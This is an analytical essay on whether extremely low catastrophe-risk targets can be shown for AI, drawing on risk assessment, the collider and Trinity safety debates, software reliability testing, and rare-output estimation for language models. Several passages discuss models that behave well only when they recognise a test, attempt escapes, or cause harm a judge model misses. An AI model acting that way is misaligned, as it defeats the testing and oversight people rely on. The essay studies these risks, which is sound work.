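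Neither improvement required an accurate total. If one scenario is a hundred times more likely than the next, analysts can be wrong about both by almost a factor of ten and still rank them correctly. Regulators use PRA alongside traditional rules, such as requirements for backup systems, and never as the only basis for a decision. Apostolakis adds that experienced analysts become more suspicious as the reported probabilities get lower.

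This is a good defence of PRA, but it doesn't help much with numeric targets. A target of one in a million applies to the total, which is the part of the analysis that PRA's defenders ask people not to rely on. The ranking can also be wrong if the analyst misses a shared cause. In the example of the three safeguards, an analyst who assumed independence would recommend a fourth safeguard, even though removing the cause that defeats the first three would reduce the risk far more.

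### Risk assessment for AI

Engineers can estimate the risk that a power grid will fail by diagramming its generators, transformers and breakers and combining their known failure rates. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that a neural network doesn't divide into parts in this way. Its behaviour also changes with further training. Their version of probabilistic risk assessment therefore asks assessors to rate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and to record the assumptions behind each choice.

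They also put a lot of effort into finding scenarios. Assessors work through a list of the system's capabilities, areas of knowledge, means of acting on the world, and the parts of society it could affect. For each item, they ask what harm would become possible if that item alone rose to its highest plausible level. Wisakanto and colleagues accept less precision to get this breadth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question". This is a sensible response to missing scenarios, but assessors who rely only on judgment can't use it to reliably distinguish a probability of one in a million from one in 100,000.

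Other researchers do try to quantify the risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) begins with historical data on how often a type of harm occurs without AI. Experts then estimate how much an AI with a given benchmark score would change each step leading to that harm, and a simulation combines their estimates. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this method to cyberattacks. Its models estimate how AI affects the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance of success at each stage, and the damage.

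Cyberattacks are a favourable case because they happen often, but Jackson and colleagues still describe serious gaps in the data. Databases of software vulnerabilities don't usually record whether attackers used AI, and as more attackers adopt it, researchers will lose the baseline of attacks carried out without it. Benchmarks can show that a model has a skill, but not how likely anyone is to use that skill for harm, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Experts can fill some gaps, but they need data to calibrate their judgment. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that the limits of relying on experts for rare, severe AI risks are underexplored.

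The gaps are larger for loss of control. Developers can measure how often current models try to get around restrictions in tests, and how often monitors catch them. They have no data on how often a system more capable than its overseers would try, how well safeguards would work against it, or whether people could regain control afterwards. A one-in-a-million estimate would depend most on these inputs.

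Better mathematics can deal with some of the dependence between inputs. A Bayesian network is a diagram of which events influence which others, with a probability for each event given the ones that affect it. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) also lists copulas, which are functions that describe how uncertain quantities vary together. With either method, analysts no longer have to assume independence, but they need numbers for the relationships, and there is even less evidence for those. The number of probabilities a Bayesian network needs can grow exponentially as the network gets more complex, and a standard one can't represent feedback, such as attackers and defenders adapting to each other.

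*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* therefore recommends probabilities for most risks and deterministic guarantees against outcomes society considers wholly unacceptable. Aviation's ban on catastrophic single failures is such a guarantee, and engineers can check compliance by going through an aircraft's components. A guarantee about alignment would have to cover how a system behaves in situations its developers haven't foreseen, so it would have the same difficulty as the list of scenarios.

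## The chance that the risk analysis itself is wrong

An analyst can list every scenario and allow for every shared cause, yet still get the probability wrong because of a mistake in the reasoning. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) works out what this means for very small risks.

Let X be a catastrophe, and let A mean that the analysis is sound. Analysts report P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if they have made no serious mistake. Anyone deciding whether to go ahead needs P(X), the chance with possible mistakes included:

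P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a developer's analysis puts the risk from an AI system at one in a billion. A reviewer thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysis has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe if it does. The possibility of a flaw then contributes

0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001

or 1 in 100,000. That is ten times a target of one in a million, whatever the analysis says. If the developer did more work and lowered the reported figure to one in a trillion, the reviewer's total would hardly change.

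The table gives the lowest total risk that a single analysis can support, for different views of how reliable it is.

| Chance of a serious flaw | Catastrophe 1 in 10 if flawed | 1 in 100 if flawed | 1 in 1,000 if flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 million |

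Ord and colleagues accept that, for risks in general, a flaw in the analysis could just as well mean that the analysts had overstated the risk. But an estimate of one in a billion can rise far more than it can fall. The correction matters much less for large risks, since adding 1 in 100,000 to a risk of 10% makes no noticeable difference. Some tiny probabilities are also trustworthy. Lottery organisers can rely on theirs because they understand how the draw works and repeat it constantly.

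### How often analyses contain mistakes

Ord and colleagues looked for evidence of how often expert work goes wrong. One study of biomedical papers found that journals had retracted only about 6 in 100,000, but estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Most retractions came from honest errors rather than misconduct. Ord and colleagues also found evidence of errors in simple arithmetic. Hospital staff got a drug dose wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though a patient's life could depend on it, and about 11% of the statistical results in a random sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors.

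These figures are old and mostly medical, and Ord and colleagues found no reliable statistics on errors in risk assessments. Many of the errors were also harmless, such as bad rounding. In the formula, a flaw should count only if it removes the reason for believing the risk is low. Someone who counts every slip as a flaw has to use a much smaller chance of catastrophe given a flaw. Still, the evidence makes it hard to claim that a long, novel analysis has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious mistake.

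Arithmetic is also only one place to go wrong. Ord and colleagues distinguish the theory, the model that applies the theory to a case, and the calculation:

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct)

Lord Kelvin estimated the Earth's age at 20–40 million years using an incomplete theory, since nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the planet from inside. In 1954, American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo bomb to yield 4–8 megatons. It yielded 15 because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. The fallout killed a fisherman on a Japanese boat. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

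The bomb designers understood the physics and knew the stakes. Analysts of AI alignment have no established theory of what goals a system will have after training, so theory is probably the weakest part of their risk analysis.

### Particle colliders

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, some people worried that it could destroy the Earth. A collision might create a strangelet, a clump of hypothetical matter that would convert every atomic nucleus it touched into more of itself. Two groups of physicists replied that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years, and the Moon and stars have survived. From this they calculated upper limits on the risk. One group's main limit was 2 in 100 million over RHIC's planned ten years.

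Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, objected to how the physicists had used these limits. One group's limit was a 2 in 100 million chance of killing everyone, which amounts to 120 expected deaths in a population of six billion. Kent doubted that anyone would have authorised RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. The same group had said the collider would be safe to run for 500 million years, but over that period the yearly risk their limit allowed gives about a 63% chance of destroying the Earth. The other group first wrote that limits as weak as one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew the claim after Kent criticised it, but Kent knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to get the collider reauthorised.

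The figures were upper bounds, consistent with a true risk of zero, and Kent wasn't claiming that the risk was anywhere near that high. But people who rely on a bound alone should ask whether they would go ahead if the true risk equalled it. Kent argued that a limit consistent with British radiation policy would be far below one in a million billion per year.

Kent mainly asked whether the limits were low enough, while Ord and colleagues asked how far anyone could trust them. The calculation behind the 2 in 100 million limit took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, or 150,000 times the limit.

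In 2005, after RHIC had been running for five years, the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out a real flaw in the safety argument. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because even if collisions destroyed most planets, anyone alive to consider the question would be on one that had survived. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and put the risk below one in a trillion per year, which was lower than the original limit. Experts had missed the flaw, but correcting it did not reveal a large danger.

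For the larger collider at CERN, near Geneva, the main fear was that it would create microscopic black holes. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano offered three arguments against a disaster:

- Several physical theories imply that such a black hole would evaporate almost immediately.
- If black holes were stable, cosmic rays would already have made dangerous ones, unless the holes could quickly lose their electric charge. Current physics suggests that a hole unable to evaporate could not do this.
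- If holes could be both stable and neutral, they would either take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will naturally last, or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

Giddings and Mangano published no probability, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk in Oxford. Any human analysis is far more likely than that to be wrong, so such a figure can only describe the risk on the assumption that the physics is right.

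Ord and colleagues thought the three arguments were much stronger together than any one alone, but not strong enough to settle whether the collider was safe. Suppose society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from it. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of a disaster that killed everyone would have to be below about 1 in 6.5 million. Even if the safety case had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues thought it too bold to assume this without further argument.

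Concern about an error in the collider's safety case may have been excessive. Nobody had evidence that the collider could make black holes at all, so disaster would have been very unlikely even if the safety case was wrong. The collider has since run for years without harm, but this is little evidence about the size of the risk, because a safe run was overwhelmingly likely whether the risk was zero or one in a million.

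The same defence doesn't work for AI. The danger from a badly aligned system doesn't depend on an undiscovered type of matter, and several heads of AI companies put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more. If the risk is 10% when the analysis is flawed, a developer can show a total risk below one in a million only if the chance of a serious flaw is below 1 in 100,000.

### Igniting the atmosphere

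There is only weak evidence that scientists calculated the probability that the first atomic bomb test, Trinity, would destroy the world and found it acceptable, though people often cite the test as an example of this.

Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* transcribes a 1991 account of the episode by Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether the heat of an atomic bomb could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became the laboratory's director, took the worry to his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe did a calculation and found the reaction incredibly unlikely. The physicist Emil Konopinski later worked on the problem in more detail.

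In a 1946 report, Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller compared the energy that fusion would add to hot air with the energy that the air would lose as radiation. Even when they assumed that nitrogen was far more reactive than they expected, the losses were always greater. Their main result was a safety factor, the ratio of energy lost to energy gained, and they gave no numeric probability of catastrophe. As Kent notes, they did mention a "distant probability" that the atmosphere could burn in some more complicated way, and they called for more work because their argument was complex and lacked good experimental support.

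The probability appeared in print in 1959, in an article in which the novelist Pearl Buck described a conversation with Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the article. Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million. Buck added that the calculated chance was slightly lower, without giving the figure. In her account, three in a million was therefore Compton's limit for going ahead rather than the estimate itself.

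Kent could find no calculation that might have produced such an estimate, but thought Compton probably did make the remark, since he apparently never corrected it. Philip Ball is more sceptical in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, because many of Buck's quotations match Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. Bethe said Compton had not seen the calculations. When Kent asked him about the estimate through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe suggested Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head".

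Bethe had already answered the claim in public after a radiation physicist, Horace Dudley, repeated it in 1975. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," he wrote. He meant that if the theory and the calculations are right, an atomic bomb can't ignite the air, however many times anyone tries. Compton's reported limit concerned how to act when unsure whether the calculations were right. Both positions can be reasonable, because the probability of ignition if the calculations are right, P(X | A), can be zero while the overall probability, P(X), is not. Bethe came close to granting this in 1946, when he wrote that some scientists might see "a remote chance" that theoretical physics was wrong at some point. By his own account, though, he was completely certain when he watched the test.

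A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flawed calculation and a 3 in 1,000 chance of ignition if it was flawed would give three in a million. There's no evidence that anyone at the time reasoned like this.

Later physicists made the conclusion safer by rechecking it with pessimistic assumptions. *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975), by the director of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, reported a new computer calculation of burning in the air. It assumed an energy source of 375 megatons and, for most of the reactions, rates 10 to 1,000 times higher than laboratories had measured. The reactions still died out after adding less than 2.5% to the source's energy. A model ocean with over 100 times the real concentration of heavy hydrogen also failed to burn. A margin that large protects against many mistakes at once, unlike an extra decimal place in a probability.

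Compton's number has also changed as people have copied it. Horgan's article gives it as one in three million, and a 2025 paper that Tegmark co-wrote gives it as 3 in 100,000. The two versions differ by a factor of 90, and neither matches Buck's. Ord and colleagues found the same sort of slip in hospitals and journals.

### The Compton constant

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) proposes that researchers estimate a "Compton constant" for artificial superintelligence, the probability that people lose control of it. Tegmark wants the companies building such systems to do the calculation themselves. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* quotes him as saying "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'" and reports his own figure as 90%. That figure rests on a model fitted to the performance of existing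 AI systems in simplified games.

Engels and colleagues point out that the constant may apply more than once if people use a trusted AI to oversee a stronger one, then use that one to oversee a stronger one still. The chance of having kept control falls with each handover, as the chance of avoiding an accident falls with each hour of flight. With one handover a month and a 1% chance of failure at each, the chance of having kept control falls to 50% in less than six years. If the chance of failure were one in a million, that would take about 58,000 years. The calculation treats the handovers as independent, which Engels and colleagues acknowledge may not be true.

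The argument about flawed analyses applies to the 90% figure too, but here it mostly pulls the estimate down. Imagine someone who thought the risk was 10% before seeing the model, and who now gives the model a 5% chance of describing superintelligence adequately. Their new estimate should be

0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 14%

If the model's estimate of the risk had instead been one in ten million, their own estimate would have dropped only to about 9.5%. A model that people trust this little can't change a sensible estimate much in either direction, and a company couldn't use one to show that it had met a strict target.

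Tegmark's proposal still has a practical advantage. If several companies published their calculations, outsiders could see and challenge the assumptions behind each one, which they cannot do when a company says only that it feels confident. This advantage would shrink if companies released only the final percentage.

### Combining several arguments

An analyst can reduce the risk from a flawed argument by adding another one that doesn't depend on it. Suppose each of two arguments has a 1 in 100 chance of being flawed, and that if either is sound the risk is negligible. If their flaws are independent, both fail 1 time in 10,000. With a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe when both fail, the total is

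1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in a million

Two fairly weak arguments therefore do better than one argument that is ten times more reliable than either, which gave 1 in 100,000.

However, the benefit is limited if the arguments share an assumption. If both rely on an assumption that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and the chance of catastrophe when it is wrong is 1 in 100, that assumption alone adds 1 in 100,000 to the risk. A third or fourth argument with the same assumption would barely reduce the total, just as a fourth safeguard doesn't help much when one cause can defeat them all.

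Safety arguments that look independent can share assumptions that are easy to miss. At RHIC, one argument was that theory showed strangelets could not form, and another was that if they could, they would already have destroyed the Moon. Kent observed that the astronomical limits also relied on theoretical assumptions about how strangelets behave, so an error in the theory might have undermined both arguments. Bethe (1946) made a similar point about igniting the atmosphere. The stars contain the same elements as air and water and don't explode, but physicists partly infer the temperatures inside stars from theory, so he treated the stars only as supplementary evidence.

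A developer might argue that an AI system is safe because it behaved well in tests and researchers who examined its internal workings found no sign of a harmful goal. Both arguments assume that the system will stay much the same after release, when it may have new tools, more memory and many copies of itself to work with. The evidence that did most to reassure people about colliders came from natural versions of the experiment, but superhuman AI has no natural version for alignment researchers to study.

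### Consequences for a target

A target of one in a million is still coherent, because it limits the total probability of catastrophe, which the formula assumes is what matters. The argument is a strong objection to a developer who calculates a risk of one in ten million and claims to have met the target. If the target applied only to the calculated figure, a developer could meet it while ignoring most of the risk.

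The argument also does not prove that a system misses its target. The 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw and the 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe given a flaw are rough judgments. A reviewer who thought each was ten times too high would get a total of one in 10 million and accept the system. The dispute would then be about two numbers that nobody can measure well, although the developer would have to defend both openly.

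Ord and colleagues respond to the objection that their own reasoning might be wrong. Even if there were a 90% chance that people should take a report's one-in-a-billion figure at face value, a 10% chance that the true figure is one in a million would make the overall risk about one in 10 million, a hundred times the reported one.

The other objection is that the argument would forbid everything, since nobody can rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that no plausible mechanism connects the two, so not dropping the pencil is just as likely to cause a disaster. There are plausible mechanisms by which AI could cause one. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny, so concern about it doesn't depend on multiplying a minute chance by enormous stakes.

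The formula also suggests that developers could meet a strict target without perfecting the analysis, by lowering the chance of catastrophe when the analysis is wrong. The Therac-20's hardware interlocks worked in much this way, keeping faulty software from injuring anyone. If an analysis of an AI system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, limits on the system that would prevent a catastrophe in 999 out of 1,000 such cases would reduce the risk from this source to 1 in a million. The developer would then need good evidence that those limits didn't depend on the same mistake.

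## How low a failure rate testing can establish

People can also check a calculated risk by running the system many times and counting its failures. That evidence doesn't depend on an analyst's list of scenarios, but it takes a lot of testing to support a very low failure rate.

### The bound from a clean run

If a system has a chance p of failing on each of n independent trials, its chance of a clean run, (1 − p)^n, is close to e^(−np) when p is small. After a clean run of n trials, testers can rule out every value of p that would have given them less than a 5% chance of seeing one. The boundary lies at

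e^(−np) = 0.05, so n = ln(20) / p ≈ 3 / p

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free testing needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 per demand | 3,000 demands |
| 1 in 10,000 per demand | 30,000 demands |
| 1 in a million per system-year | 3 million system-years |
| 1 in a billion per hour | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years |

A demand is an occasion on which a standby system, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown, has to act. Testers can run copies in parallel, so a million copies could accumulate the 3 million system-years in three years. But the copies have to face different situations, because a million copies of one program that all receive the same inputs amount to little more than a single trial.

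The 95% confidence level means that a system with a failure rate of p or higher will pass the test at most 5% of the time. A system that passed doesn't necessarily have a 95% chance of having a failure rate below p, because that also depends on what share of the systems tested have a rate of p or higher. If every system submitted has a failure rate slightly above p, so does every system that passes.

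Raising confidence from 95% to 99.9% takes only a little over twice as many failure-free trials, about 6.9/p instead of 3/p, but each tenfold reduction in the target failure rate p takes ten times as many. At 95% confidence, a single failure during the test raises the requirement from 3/p to about 4.7/p. A system also has to be much better than its target to have a good chance of completing 3/p trials without a failure. A system with a true failure rate of exactly p will fail at least once in 95% of such tests, and one with a tenth of that rate will still do so in about a quarter of them.

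### Why software is harder

Engineers can often show that a steel beam is safe by loading it well beyond what it will carry in use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why this doesn't work for software. Software fails when particular combinations of events trigger mistakes in its design, and there is usually no equivalent of a heavier load that makes every failure more likely.

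They worked out what someone with no prior opinion should believe after watching a program run for t₀ hours without failing. Such a person starts by treating every failure rate λ as equally plausible. After the clean run, the weight on each rate is proportional to e^(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of surviving another t hours over those weights gives

P(no failure for another t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

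Without strong prior beliefs about a system's reliability, 1,000 hours of testing without a failure give even odds of another 1,000 failure-free hours and a one-in-ten chance of another 9,000. Even odds of a billion failure-free hours would require a billion hours of failure-free testing. People who want even odds of a million failure-free hours but will test for only a thousand would need to more or less believe, before testing, that the system can run that long without failing.

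*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, considers a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing, and testers running 10,000 copies would still wait an average of 114 years to see one failure. The paper finds one exception. If a system receives one input a month and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, they can get through 1.14 million years of inputs in 16 days. Flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second, so testers can't speed them up in this way.

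Finding and fixing faults doesn't solve the problem. In one military command system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, testers increased the total running time almost twelvefold, but the estimated time between failures rose less than fourfold. Testers find the frequent faults first, so each later fix takes longer to reach and improves the program less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the debugging records of six experimental programs and estimated that testers would need between 45,000 and 680,000 years to find the last fault that kept each program from meeting the target.

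Another idea was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote on each answer. If three versions each fail independently once in a million runs, a majority will be wrong only about three times in a trillion. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini give one reason this can happen even when teams never speak to each other, because some inputs are hard for everyone.

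Testers also can't confirm that software versions fail independently when joint failures are very rare. Butler and Finelli imagine two versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, both versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably show no joint failure, and the testers might wrongly claim a rate of one in 10 billion.

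A developer's record also gives limited reassurance. If someone starts from ignorance and sees n successes in n projects, they should put the chance that the next project succeeds at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes that is 11 in 12, and Littlewood and Strigini think even this is optimistic because projects are never fully alike. They expected that combining all these kinds of evidence would only slightly raise the reliability anyone could demonstrate.

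They did not conclude that very strict targets are meaningless. By an estimate they quote, a critical system that fails once in a billion hours has about a 10% chance of failing somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. An aircraft has many such systems, so a target that strict is reasonable. Some products reach very high reliability. American telephone switches, for example, reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But engineers can confirm such reliability only after long service, so a team could meet a very strict target without knowing it.

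### Adding prior belief cautiously

Littlewood and Strigini's calculation depends on what the observer believed beforehand, and few assessors can honestly state a full probability distribution over failure rates. Researchers later developed conservative Bayesian inference, in which assessors state only the beliefs they can defend. The calculation then uses whichever distribution consistent with those beliefs is least favourable to the reliability claim. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes the method.

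Suppose an assessor is 90% sure, from the way a team built a system, that it fails no more than once in a million demands. The least favourable distribution puts that 90% at exactly one in a million (ε) and the other 10% just above the rate being claimed (b). After n demands without failure, the confidence that the rate is no worse than b is

0.9e^(−nε) / (0.9e^(−nε) + 0.1e^(−nb))

To claim a failure rate of at most one in 10,000 with 95% confidence, the assessor needs about 7,500 demands without a failure, a quarter of the 30,000 that testing alone would require.

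The gain disappears if the assessor wants to claim a failure rate of one in a million. b then equals ε, and confidence stays at 90% however long the tests run, because the other 10% of the assessor's belief could be in a rate only slightly above one in a million, which tests would barely distinguish from one in a million. Strong prior belief can therefore reduce the testing needed to support a modest claim, but a very strict claim still rests almost entirely on the belief.

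With weaker beliefs, the method can return no confidence at all. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) defends such results, arguing that they show which unfavourable possibilities the evidence hasn't excluded. It also discusses what to do when a test finds a failure and engineers fix the fault. Earlier work by Littlewood and David Wright found that keeping the whole record, including the failure, and assuming the fix changed nothing is more cautious than restarting the count from zero.

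### What regulators did instead

Aviation regulators kept the one-in-a-billion figure, originally calculated for Concorde, but did not apply it to software errors. According to a passage that Littlewood and Strigini quote, the group that wrote the industry's software standard looked for a way to estimate how likely errors are to remain after checking, but found none it could trust enough. The standard instead sets out good practice in development and documentation, and gives no failure rate. *Design for Validation* reports that Britain's Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320, which depends on flight-critical computers, although the authority's head of avionics, Brian Perry, admitted that it could not fully verify the software.

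Littlewood and Strigini criticised this arrangement because, if an aircraft's safety requires a very low failure rate, following a required process can't show that the software achieves it. The defence is that a regulator who insisted on proof would have to ban complex software from aircraft, including software that protects against pilots' mistakes. IEC 61508, a general industrial standard, gives statistics a larger role. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the standard highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level, while recognising that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

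Under guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini cite, British nuclear regulators did not let operators claim that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. Any reliability beyond that had to come from other parts of the plant.

The Sizewell B reactor in Suffolk shows how such a limit affects a design. In 1989 a minister told Parliament that a computer-based system would protect the reactor against every fault, while a second system without computers would cover "the less unlikely faults" (Hansard, 1989). Suppose the software fails once in 10,000 demands, the best that an operator could claim. A fault that occurs once in ten years would then go unstopped once in 100,000 years. Adding a second system that fails once in 1,000 demands makes this once in 100 million years, provided the two fail independently. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 years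 would go unstopped just as rarely with the software alone, which explains why the second system would cover only the more frequent faults.

Some doubts remained despite the second system. The Independent reported that the British Computer Society had told the regulator the software was too long and complex to be completely reliable. According to Hansard's *Sizewell B*, the regulator refused to let the software operate until the company had made an acceptable safety case.

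This kind of limit caps the reliability people may claim, and using it as an estimate of actual reliability causes problems. A research report for the Office for Nuclear Regulation found that analysts lacked guidance on realistic software failure rates, so software failures could artificially dominate their risk models of a plant.

A regulator of AI could copy this approach, for example by letting developers claim no better than a 1 in 1,000 chance that alignment training has left a dangerous flaw. A developer with a target of one in a million would then need other safeguards that fail no more than 1 time in 1,000 when the flaw is there. Sizewell B's designers could separate the second system from the first by building it without computers. But a safeguard against a superhuman AI would have to work even if the AI understood it better than its designers did.

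### Estimating rare outputs of language models

Developers of language models can run far more trials than engineers could in 1993. Deployed models answer billions of queries a day (Jones, Tong et al., 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*). Three billion answers without a failure would rule out a failure rate of one in a billion. A popular service might produce that many answers in a few days, but they would count as evidence only if every one could be judged.

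Suppose a service answers a billion queries a day. A failure rate of one in a billion would still allow an average of one failure a day. If the target is a one-in-a-million chance of any catastrophe in a year, the allowed rate is about one catastrophe per 365 quadrillion queries, and verifying it would take the service three million years of operation without a catastrophe. A faster service would need just as long, because the same yearly allowance would be spread over more queries.

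Researchers have therefore looked for ways to learn about rare failures without waiting for them. Jones and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, measured how likely each test query was to produce a harmful output, instead of only recording whether it did. They looked at how the probability for the riskiest query grows with the number of queries. In their data, the negative logarithm of that probability shrank by a roughly constant factor with each tenfold increase in queries. For example, suppose the riskiest query in 100 produces a harmful output one time in a million, and the riskiest in 1,000 does so one time in 10,000. The negative logarithm has then fallen by a third. If the pattern continues, the probability is about 1 in 460 for the riskiest of 10,000 queries and 1 in 60 for the riskiest of 100,000.

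They tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the risk of the riskiest query among as many as 90,000. The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 34% of them were too low. A simpler statistical model's forecasts were too low 72% of the time.

Jones and colleagues' forecasts can give useful warnings, but they aren't verified bounds. Each forecast uses only the ten riskiest test queries and has no stated confidence level. The method also assumes that test queries and real ones come from the same source. Jones and colleagues checked it on deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test. They think it would extend to billions of queries, but checking that would require running billions of queries.

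A second method, importance sampling, makes the failure more common on purpose and then corrects for the change. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered a model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often. If the altered model is 5,000 times more likely than the original to produce a certain harmful answer, each appearance of that answer counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. They estimated probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers, 10 to 20 times fewer than ordinary sampling needed.

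Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated much lower rates by retraining a copy of the model to produce the rare event. They compared their estimates for more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, with probabilities they had worked out separately. For events rarer than one in 10 million, their method was on average over 800 times more efficient than ordinary sampling in the settings they could check best. On their smaller model, 95% of repeated estimates fell within a factor of about 16 of the truth, on average, which would be precise enough to distinguish one in a billion from one in a million.

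These were small models, with 120 million and 2.6 billion adjustable parameters, and the researchers knew exactly which event they were looking for. The estimate from importance sampling will also usually be too low if the altered model rarely produces some kind of failure that the original does produce, and the error may not be visible in the sample. A fault tree has the same weakness when it omits a scenario.

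All of these methods need a judge to decide what counts as failure. Angell and colleagues used another AI model as the judge. They acknowledge that such judges make mistakes and that a capable misaligned system could cause harm its judge doesn't notice.

### What changes with superhuman systems

As Littlewood and Strigini stressed, reliability always refers to a particular environment. Language models are extremely sensitive to theirs. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests without changing their meaning, and in one case the estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about 1 in 200 billion to 1 in 670. Even an impractically large test of the original wording alone could have underestimated the risk in ordinary use by a factor of 300 million. By testing many wordings, Angell and colleagues could predict the risk from unseen requests, but those requests came from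 the same collection as the ones they tested. A superhuman system would probably face tasks that no tester had thought of, including some that resulted from its own actions.

Developers also keep changing their models. If a company replaces its model every three months, it would need 12 million copies running without failure to collect 3 million system-years before the next version arrives. Keeping the old record after a fix is cautious only if the fix did no harm. Further training can change a model's behaviour in many areas at once, so a clean record for one version may be weak evidence that the next is reliable.

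A catastrophe would also end the test, whereas software engineers can watch a program crash in a laboratory, fix it and continue. Verifying a catastrophe rate of one in a million per year by running a real superhuman system would require 3 million system-years. If the true rate were one in 1,000, testers should expect about 3,000 catastrophes over those system-years, and nobody could continue after the first. Developers can instead count lesser failures in a sealed environment, such as escape attempts, but they then have to estimate how often such an attempt would succeed outside it, and they have no trials of that.

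The bound also assumes that a system behaves the same in a test as in use. Suppose a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and recognises a share r of them. Only the unrecognised tests provide evidence, so n clean tests rule out failure rates above

3 / ((1 − r) × n)

If the model recognises 99 tests in 100 and behaves well in those, three million clean tests show only that its failure rate is below about 1 in 10,000. If it recognises all of them, they set no limit on the failure rate, however many are run. Testers would need to know what share of tests the model recognises, and a model with a reason to hide its behaviour might also have a reason to hide its suspicions.

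The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, studies rare failures partly out of concern that models may behave well only during training. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) began with very small models of one to four layers. They estimated the probability that a random input would make a model output one particular fragment of text, where that probability was between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Importance sampling gave better estimates than extrapolating from the model's internal activity, and both did better than ordinary sampling.

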